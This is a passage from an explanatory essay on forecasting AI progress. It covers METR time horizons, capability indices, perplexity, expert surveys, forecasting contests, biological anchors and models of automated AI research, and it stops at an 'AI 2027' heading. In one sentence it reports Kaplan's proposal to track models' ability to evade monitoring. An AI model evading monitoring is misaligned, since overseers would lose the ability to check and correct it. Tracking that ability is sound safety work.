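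Later evidence weakens the optimistic reading. Epoch AI found accelerating progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which also makes it easier to train models on them by trial and error. METR has since added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR reports improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but models may have started from a very low level.

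The gap also appears in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quantified the gap by comparing horizons inferred from test scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

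Part of Naam's gap may come from whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software, because they didn't know the code. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A 27-hour horizon may correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours for an experienced employee. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would need, this alone reduces the gap to between twofold and eightfold.

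Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which matters a great deal at 80% success. With the formula h/(h + d), a 15% share of impossible tasks cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter, and with a share above 20% even a perfect worker couldn't reach 80% success. But a fixed share wouldn't slow the horizon's growth, so it can't explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Staff may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. If they didn't, the slow growth is the strongest evidence that the METR trend overstates how fast AI is becoming useful for research.

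### Indices and S-curves

Combining many tests is another way to get around the ceiling on individual ones. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 pairings of a machine-learning task with a dataset, much as a stock-market index combines share prices. The index rises when a system beats a record or when researchers introduce a new test, so it can keep rising after systems reach the ceiling on old tests, but it also partly measures how active the field is.

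They then explained the index by two inputs that METR's trend leaves out, computing power and researchers. Their formula gives computing power little weight, so the usual pace of hardware improvement cannot fully explain how fast the index rose. They suggest that AI took a growing share of the world's computing. If AI's computing power doubled every six months, as the computing power used to train leading models did, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.5 years even with a constant number of researchers, close to the index's own. A forecaster can use this approach, but not METR's trend, to estimate what would happen if companies stopped buying chips or hiring. The result depends on guesses about how much computing power AI research received.

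Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses AI systems' scores on many tests to jointly estimate each system's ability and each test's difficulty. Epoch AI extends the index's trend to make what it calls a naive forecast. In one version, leading systems gained about 0.6 units a year, the same as the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units have no meaning outside the index, so the forecast predicts a future score but not what a system with that score could do.

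Some forecasters expect an S-curve instead. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled AI history as a series of waves, each rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. They fitted a sum of several logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In their fit, the present wave grows fastest around 2024 and declines around 2035 to 2040, unless a fundamental innovation starts another wave. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

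Growth in measured ability has instead sped up so far. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's doubling time has shortened too. This doesn't refute the fit, which describes how many notable systems people build, not how good they are. But it does undermine the conclusion about a singularity, which depends on ability. The later decline remains possible.

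Such a decline is hard to detect in early data. A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential it started on, and at 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below. Time horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a bend could stay hidden until the horizon was about halfway to its ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a competing hypothesis to METR's results for 15 leading models. METR's exponential fits those results closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but an exponential would also closely fit the early part of an S-curve. METR still found exponential growth in November 2026, nine months after that paper appeared, though a bend that had already begun might not have been visible yet.

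### The choice of scale

Whether AI progress counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale for temperature, no measure of AI ability has equal units. A higher score usually means a better system, but a ten-point gain may be a huge improvement at one level and almost none at another. If Lewis is right, the data can be used to rank AI systems but not to establish whether progress is speeding up.

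The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as in chess. A gain of 120 rating points doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly and its odds double every 2.4 years. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the time horizon works like a rating, so a steady rise on Epoch's index and an exponential rise in time horizons could describe the same improvement.

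Time horizons can also become infinite without infinite ability. Suppose that a task consists of one-hour steps and that a single mistake ruins it. A system that completes each step with probability s then has a horizon of ln(0.5)/ln(s) hours. Let its success rate per step rise by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Success on each step | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 8.3 hours |
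| 2 | 94% | 11 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 17 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 4.5 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The horizon has a finite-time singularity even though reliability improves at a constant rate and nothing feeds back into research. If the failure rate halved every year instead, the horizon would roughly double every year and never become infinite. Real systems can recover from mistakes, and their improvement at this is one reason horizons have grown. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 came from repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs by the later model o1.

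They also note that a system able to do every task human experts can do, at least half the time, would have an infinite horizon by definition. If such a system ever arrives, the trend must become faster than exponential at some point. Horizons that double faster and faster are therefore not evidence of an intelligence explosion on their own, because they could equally mean that AI is approaching the reliability of a competent person.

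### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring models by their perplexity, which requires no set of tasks and no data on how long humans take to complete them. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the main stage of training, and before developers train it further by reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki suggested that companies use perplexity to set common limits, and pass each limit only when they understand and can monitor their models well enough.

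Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for forecasting is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives them from Kaplan's article, show how much that can be:

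| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on an ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but has a lower ability score than the reasoning models o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan adds that companies could shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. A cap on loss might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

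The history of OpenAI's curve supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A forecaster who tracked loss would have seen a standstill from 2023 to late 2025, while the longest time horizon grew from minutes to about five hours. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

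Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the share of progress that loss does not capture, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all downloadable reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Kaplan would rather track general ability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

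## Asking experts and forecasters

People can take into account things that no fitted curve includes, such as a data centre under construction or an experiment that has just failed. When an AI researcher gives a date in a survey, the growth model behind it is whatever the researcher has in mind, and nobody else can inspect it. Readers can check only how the respondents were chosen, the questions worded and the answers combined.

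### Opinion before 1985

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, so one could only collect opinions. He reported a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

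The poll's median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was not especially optimistic for a field known for its optimism. The date looks like a good forecast today, but more than a quarter of the respondents were certainly wrong, the answers fell into very broad categories, and the poll didn't ask how confident anyone was.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, applied a more elaborate procedure, the Delphi method, to AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had used it for forecasts of science, automation and war, which Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe. Panel members answer questionnaires separately, so a persuasive speaker can't sway the others and nobody has to defend an opinion in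 public. It works like this:

1. Each expert spreads the probability of an event over several future periods.
2. The analysts work out the year by which that expert's probability reaches 50%.
3. They find the median of these years, and the range that contains the middle half of them.
4. They send the results back, ask people with unusual answers for their reasons, and repeat the exercise.

Of the 82 respondents, 35 worked at RAND. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. For chemical control of heredity, the middle half narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015 after feedback. The median for drugs that control personality moved from 2050 to 2000 after the analysts reworded the question. Gordon and Helmer were unsure how much of this change came from the clearer wording and how much from people changing their minds. Agreement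 is weak evidence of accuracy, since people who read the same summary of one another's opinions may converge on a wrong date.

### Pooling the answers

Most later surveys ask each person for the years by which the chance of some event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Analysts can then take the median year for each probability, or fit a probability curve to each person's answers and average the curves.

Suppose three experts each think AI has a constant chance of arriving in any given year. The first gives a 50% chance that it arrives within 10 years, the second within 40 years and the third within 160 years.

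| Chance that AI has arrived | Median of the three answers | Average of the three curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 40 years | 35 years |
| 90% | 133 years | 284 years |

Averaging the experts' curves and taking medians give nearly the same dates in the middle of the range but very different dates at the ends. This is because averaging preserves the experts' disagreement, while the medians reflect the view of a single moderate expert. Anyone preparing for an early arrival therefore needs to know which method a survey used before relying on its 10% date.

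### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of AI. The predicted date was most often 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains what went wrong. The data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and the analysis apparently mistook the entry "expert authority" for a label meaning "expert". Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given a reason on that occasion. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong then compared four groups in an edited version of the data:

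| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So forecasts vary with background, though the table can't show whose were more accurate. People who choose to work on general AI presumably do so partly because they expect it soon.

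The clustering at 10 to 25 years remained after the correction in every group except the last. Good, for example, guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave a date 16 years away, and in 1970, by Muehlhauser's account, he moved it to about 1994, 24 years away.

A forecast date for AI can keep receding without wishful thinking. Someone who thinks AI has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year will always see an even chance of it arriving within about 17 years. If AI still hasn't arrived after 50 years, that is only moderate evidence against the 4% estimate, which implies a 13% chance of waiting that long.

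The collected predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. For the years 1971 to 1992, the collectors found only three predictions, two by Moravec and one by Waltz. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and the researchers who wrote them may have been more sceptical than those who did. Some famous predictions are also doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying this.

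Questions with a near deadline give a better test. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on political and economic questions, whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The institute's 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, puts the specialists' forecast at 8.6% and the superforecasters' at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Knowing the field helped somewhat, but both groups had expected much slower progress. One question can't establish a general rule, and an event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve.

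### Surveys of AI researchers

Between 2005 and 2012, several small surveys asked about human-level AI. Coefficient Giving notes that most of them reached either groups that were mostly not AI scientists or people especially enthusiastic about human-level AI. In AI Impacts' list, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI and 2085 among 26 respondents to a 2005 technology survey. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) put the chance at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150, based on a small, self-selected group of conference participants.

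Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They asked when machines, without human help, could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In another version of the question, they asked about every occupation instead of every task. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported those from 2023.

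| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better, they can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is about 70 to 100 years later in all three surveys. In 2016, people who were asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. The gap between the two wordings is far larger than the change in either date between surveys.

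Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that another choice of wording also changed the answers. Some researchers in 2016 were asked in how many years there would be an even chance of human-level AI, and their median answer was 40. Others were asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* concluded that the researchers contradict each other "and quite often themselves". A few dozen of them were certain that human-level AI would arrive before 2050, so the survey at least refuted the claim that no serious researcher expected it so soon.

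The 2016 survey also asked about feedback. It asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task, and to give the chance of explosive technological improvement worldwide within two years. The median answer was 20%. Like Solomonoff's equations, this answer is a conditional projection, but two years is a short time limit. In Solomonoff's original scenario, the first two years look like ordinary growth, so someone who fully accepted his model could have answered close to zero. A median of 20% therefore doesn't show that respondents rejected the feedback loop.

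The date by which respondents expected AI to outdo people at every task hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier within one year, after ChatGPT came out. A typical respondent had presumably learned no new theory of AI in those months, but had seen what the systems could do. Respondents in 2016 also expected AI to outdo people at translation by 2024, which was about right, and at high-school essays by 2026, which was rather too late.

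A newer panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published its first results in November 2025. It avoids the phrase "human-level" and instead describes several scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. On average, the experts gave this a 23% chance and gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. The 28% looks too high after the AI results in mathematics in 2026.

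### What researchers expect from automated AI research

Surveys collect numbers without the reasons behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers for their reasons, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

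Seventeen of the interviewees described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then at parts of AI research, and finally at all of it. Company researchers mostly saw a clear way to get there through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, but only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of self-improvement.

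The doubts match the bottlenecks in the growth models fairly closely. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and many expected the choosing to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that a few exceptional ideas account for most of the value, whereas AI models tend to learn what is typical.

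Field and colleagues offer several explanations for the split between companies and universities. People inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail one after another. But believers tend to leave academia for the companies, which need to impress investors. Academics win respect by criticising and risk ridicule if they talk about an intelligence explosion. These explanations can all be true at once, so a forecaster can't settle the disagreement by deciding which group knows more.

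The interviews also can't show how common each opinion is. The team invited 182 people, and 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations. The team defined an intelligence explosion in terms of *exponential* growth that no longer needs people, so a participant could accept the definition without expecting growth faster than exponential or a returns ratio above 1.

Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half thought companies would keep a model for internal use if it could speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected public release. This matters for every other forecasting method, because if the first group is right, anyone who extrapolates from public models will be using old data just when progress speeds up.

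### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can give a probability or a date and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts and scores people once the answer is known. Its best-known question on AI, from 2020, is when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, do well on academic exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. The date therefore depends on robotics as well as the abilities needed for AI research.

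In 2020 the median forecast for AGI was around 2070, about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 it had moved to 2031, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Forecasters who expect to move their estimate earlier next year should move it now, so changes in a good forecast should be hard to predict. A long series of changes in the same direction, like this one, suggests that people reacted too slowly. But a series of real surprises would produce the same pattern, and Metaculus's users certainly had some, such as the sudden improvement in language models.

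### Machines as forecasters

AI systems now compete against people in forecasting contests. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

Another comparison tested a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Metaculus's scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it, for example 61% against 50%. A 0.26-point lead is equivalent to 50.1% against 50%.

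That is a very fast improvement, and it makes machines a cheap source of competent judgement on many questions. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict when AI research will be automated. The contest questions are resolved within months, and most resemble past events that a forecaster can learn from, but no person or machine has a track record of predicting automation of this kind.

### Solomonoff's limits on prediction

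In 1985 Solomonoff expected very intelligent machines to become better forecasters than people, and he listed five limits that would remain:

1. The forecaster's models are never the best possible.
2. The forecaster has only so much computing power.
3. A public prediction can change what happens.
4. Quantum mechanics makes some events unpredictable.
5. People can bias the answer through the data they supply or the way they put the question.

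He thought that machines at Milestone G would ease the first two limits because they would have much better models and far more computing power. The contests of 2026 suggest that such help has begun to arrive long before Milestone G. Quantum mechanics hardly matters here, since experts' AI forecasts differ by decades for more ordinary reasons.

The way a question is framed can bias the answer, as the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations shows. Solomonoff thought that machines with independent access to all available information would be less vulnerable to selected data, but no less vulnerable to badly framed questions. A machine that answers questions about human-level AI has the same problem, because somebody has to define the term.

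Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, an objection Gordon and Helmer had already listed to their own study. Suppose governments slow AI down more when the published date is sooner, so that a forecast of d years makes AI arrive after 30 − d/2 years. If the forecaster publishes 10 years, AI takes 25, and if the forecaster publishes 30, it takes 15. Only a forecast of 20 years comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that at least one possible forecast will come true if published, provided the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds smoothly to the forecast.

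Reactions to a forecast may not be smooth, though. Suppose AI would arrive in 12 years if nobody intervened, but governments would impose a ten-year halt in response to any forecast under 15 years. AI would then arrive in 22 years if the forecast was under 15 years and in 12 years otherwise, so every date the forecaster could publish would be wrong. Solomonoff called such predictions self-denying.

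He also considered "self-conforming" predictions, where several different forecasts may be correct. If investors believe a forecast that AI will arrive in 10 years, they may buy enough chips to make it come true, while a forecast of 30 years may drive them away and so come true as well. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate partly because it had influenced when AI arrived.

AI companies plan around such judgements. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe themselves as highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour safety measures that the company could put in place quickly. An imprecise forecast can be useful in this way, but another company might respond to the same date by buying more chips, and so speed up the arrival of powerful AI.

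When several different predictions would each come true if published, Solomonoff proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines for choosing among them, or having a person choose which one to publish. The choice was easy in his example, because many people would be hurt under one prediction and none under the other. Choosing which predicted date for AI to publish is harder, because an early date may encourage both precautions and a race.

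## Models that combine the parts into a date

A forecaster who builds a model has to write down each step, whereas survey respondents rarely show their reasoning. Most models since the 1990s set a level of computing power or ability that AI must reach, then project the factors that drive progress towards it. Newer models add a growth law for how AI speeds up its own progress. Because the inputs are uncertain, modellers usually repeat the calculation thousands of times with different values (a Monte Carlo simulation) and count how often AI reaches the required level by each year.

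### Two estimates of the brain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early calculation of this kind in 1997, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998). He took a low and a high estimate of the brain's computing power and worked out when the fastest supercomputer would match each. The low estimate was Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the high estimate, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. The fastest machine in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second.

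| Brain's computing power | If speed doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 2015 | 2024 |

The choice of estimate for the brain's computing power moves the date by 11 to 16 years, more than the choice of doubling time does. Bostrom added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to a machine with that much power. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ between 2016 and 2018, so the hardware forecast was good.

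He expected the software to come from neuroscience, as researchers worked out the brain's learning rules and copied enough of its structure. On that basis, he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. That period has not ended, but the development of language models has drawn very little on the approach he described.

### Biological anchors

Joseph Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report (2020), the source of the earlier estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, compared several ways of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain. One counts what neurons and synapses do, and another scales up from a part of the brain that programmers can imitate, as Moravec did. A third uses the brain's energy consumption to set a limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can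 erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second. He gave no date for AI, because running a mind on a powerful enough computer also requires the right program.

In the same year, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to *train* such a program. The lowest of Cotra's "biological anchors" was 10²⁴ operations, the total for a brain that performs 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds. The highest was 10⁴¹, a rough total for every nervous system in the history of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, based on how much data a neural network comparable to the brain might need. The target was "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

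The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Choose the number of operations that training would take with the software of 2020.
2. Project how many operations a dollar will buy.
3. Project the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run.
4. Project how much better software will reduce the operations needed.
5. Find the first year in which somebody can afford the run.
6. Repeat for every plausible requirement, and weight each date by the probability of its requirement.

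The following simplified version uses round numbers close to Cotra's. In 2025 the largest budget for a training run is $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Software is four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 software. The budget doubles every two years until it reaches $400 billion in the early 2040s, roughly 1% of the American economy at that time. Price-performance and software efficiency each double every two and a half years. The probabilities in the table are invented.

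| Operations needed | First affordable | Probability of this requirement | Chance of AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 10³⁰ | 2032 | 15% | 20% |
| 10³³ | 2040 | 25% | 45% |
| 10³⁶ | 2051 | 25% | 70% |

The remaining 30% covers higher requirements and the possibility that computing alone is never enough. The probability reaches 50% in the 2040s. Cotra's own median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

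A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only seven to eleven years. The assumed growth rates turned out to be the weaker part of the forecast. Measurements for recent years suggest that software efficiency doubles every eight months and the computing used in the largest training runs doubles every six. At those rates, a requirement of 10³³ could be met by about 2029 instead of 2040.

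### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Moravec had taken a number from biology, found the year in which computers would reach it, and got 2010. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had done the same with a different number. In his view, brains and AI programs use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also objected to treating software progress as a smooth trend in efficiency, because a new method can do things that the old ones could not do however much computing they used. He pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away, which is how far ahead AI forecasters have traditionally put their target dates.

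Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that the anchors are more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If training a brain-sized network by brute force becomes affordable this century, AI will probably arrive by then, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. That claim is more modest than a median of 2050 and easier to defend. It still assumes, as Moravec's forecast did, that somebody will know what to do with the computing power. Unlike Moravec, who estimated only the cost of the machine that runs a mind, Cotra included training and spread the estimate over many orders of magnitude.

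Later events gave each side some support. Yudkowsky suspected that 2050 was too late, and by 2022 Cotra had moved the median to 2040. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. On the other hand, the change came from training larger versions of a 2017 network design with far more computing, as the anchors assumed, and not from a wholly new kind of AI.

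The AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based method has a surprisingly good record. In a 1999 book, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds for 2028 since 2001. Those dates now look far better than the ones most of their contemporaries would have given. But a few well-known successes are weak evidence for a method, and Moravec used the same one to publish a forecast of 2010, which was too early.

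### Automating research one share at a time

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) kept the training requirement from Cotra's biological anchors and added a feedback loop, missing from her trends, in which AI speeds up its own development. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI gradually automates as it improves.

The quantity that grows is "effective compute", the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. At one level of effective compute, AI can do 20% of the tasks, and at some higher level it can do them all. The share of tasks already automated and the computing available for experiments and for running AI workers determine how much research gets done. A growth law like Jones's gives the resulting improvement in software, which raises effective compute and so automates more tasks.

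As a simplified example, suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of the tasks as to do 20% of them. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, and software supplies half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. By Amdahl's law, software improves twice as fast when machines do half the tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Months without feedback | Months with feedback |
|---|---|---|
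| 20% to 40% | 12 | 9.9 |
| 40% to 60% | 12 | 8.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 12 | 5.5 |
| 80% to 100% | 12 | 2.1 |
| Whole transition | 48 | 25.5 |

Feedback roughly halves the length of the transition, with most of the time saved at the end. The example leaves out diminishing returns and scarce experiments, which Davidson included. The size of the gap matters just as much. With a gap of 100 instead of 10,000, the transition takes about a year. Nobody has a good way to measure that gap, because it depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the first.

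With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date of full automation. Computing and software then grew faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so replacing forecasts of the inputs with measurements moved the date roughly a decade earlier. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### How quick and how big

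In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled software progress after a company has AI able to do all its research, without estimating when that would happen. They assumed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

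In their version, research effort depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments. That halves the benefit of extra labour, so their returns ratio, also called r, is half of λ/β. Progress accelerates when this reduced r is above 1. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles. A further rule lowers r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. This removes the finite-time singularity that the plain growth law would have for r above 1.

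| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio r, reduced for scarce computing | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

None of these values comes directly from data. For the initial speed-up, five surveyed researchers gave answers that implied about 10 when asked for a single figure and 28 when asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious. To reach r = 1.2, they started with a measurement of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to allow for smarter AI, raised it again for improvements after training, and then cut it three times to account for fixed hardware and easy gains running out. Several of those adjustments are larger than the difference between 1.2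 and 1.

The ceiling is even more speculative. They assumed that the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations to train, 10,000 times a human lifetime's worth. Better software might close that gap and then exceed the brain's efficiency by a factor of 10,000 to 10 billion, because people learn slowly, spend much of their lives on irrelevant material and cannot copy their knowledge to one another.

With all four medians, software doubles about 35 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before. Half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing, on their assumption, so 35 doublings are equivalent to about 4.4 years of ordinary AI progress. Changing one input at a time gives approximately this:

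| Change from the median case | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.5 |
| r = 0.6 | 1.4 |
| r = 2.4 | 10 |

At r = 2.4, software nearly reaches the ceiling within the year, so how far it gets depends on the ceiling, which is the most speculative input. With a low initial speed-up, progress is much less dramatic, even though r is still above 1.

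In the full simulation, the chance of making at least three years of progress in one year was about 60%, and the chance of making at least ten was about 20%. Allowing time to train new models hardly changed these results. Starting from partial automation raised the second figure to about a third, probably because that version also used more favourable inputs. Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the exact numbers, but they conclude that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year, though not thirty times unless somebody finds a radically different approach. Their projection is conditional, and fairly sober compared with the days or weeks that writers on the subject have often imagined.

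### AI 2027

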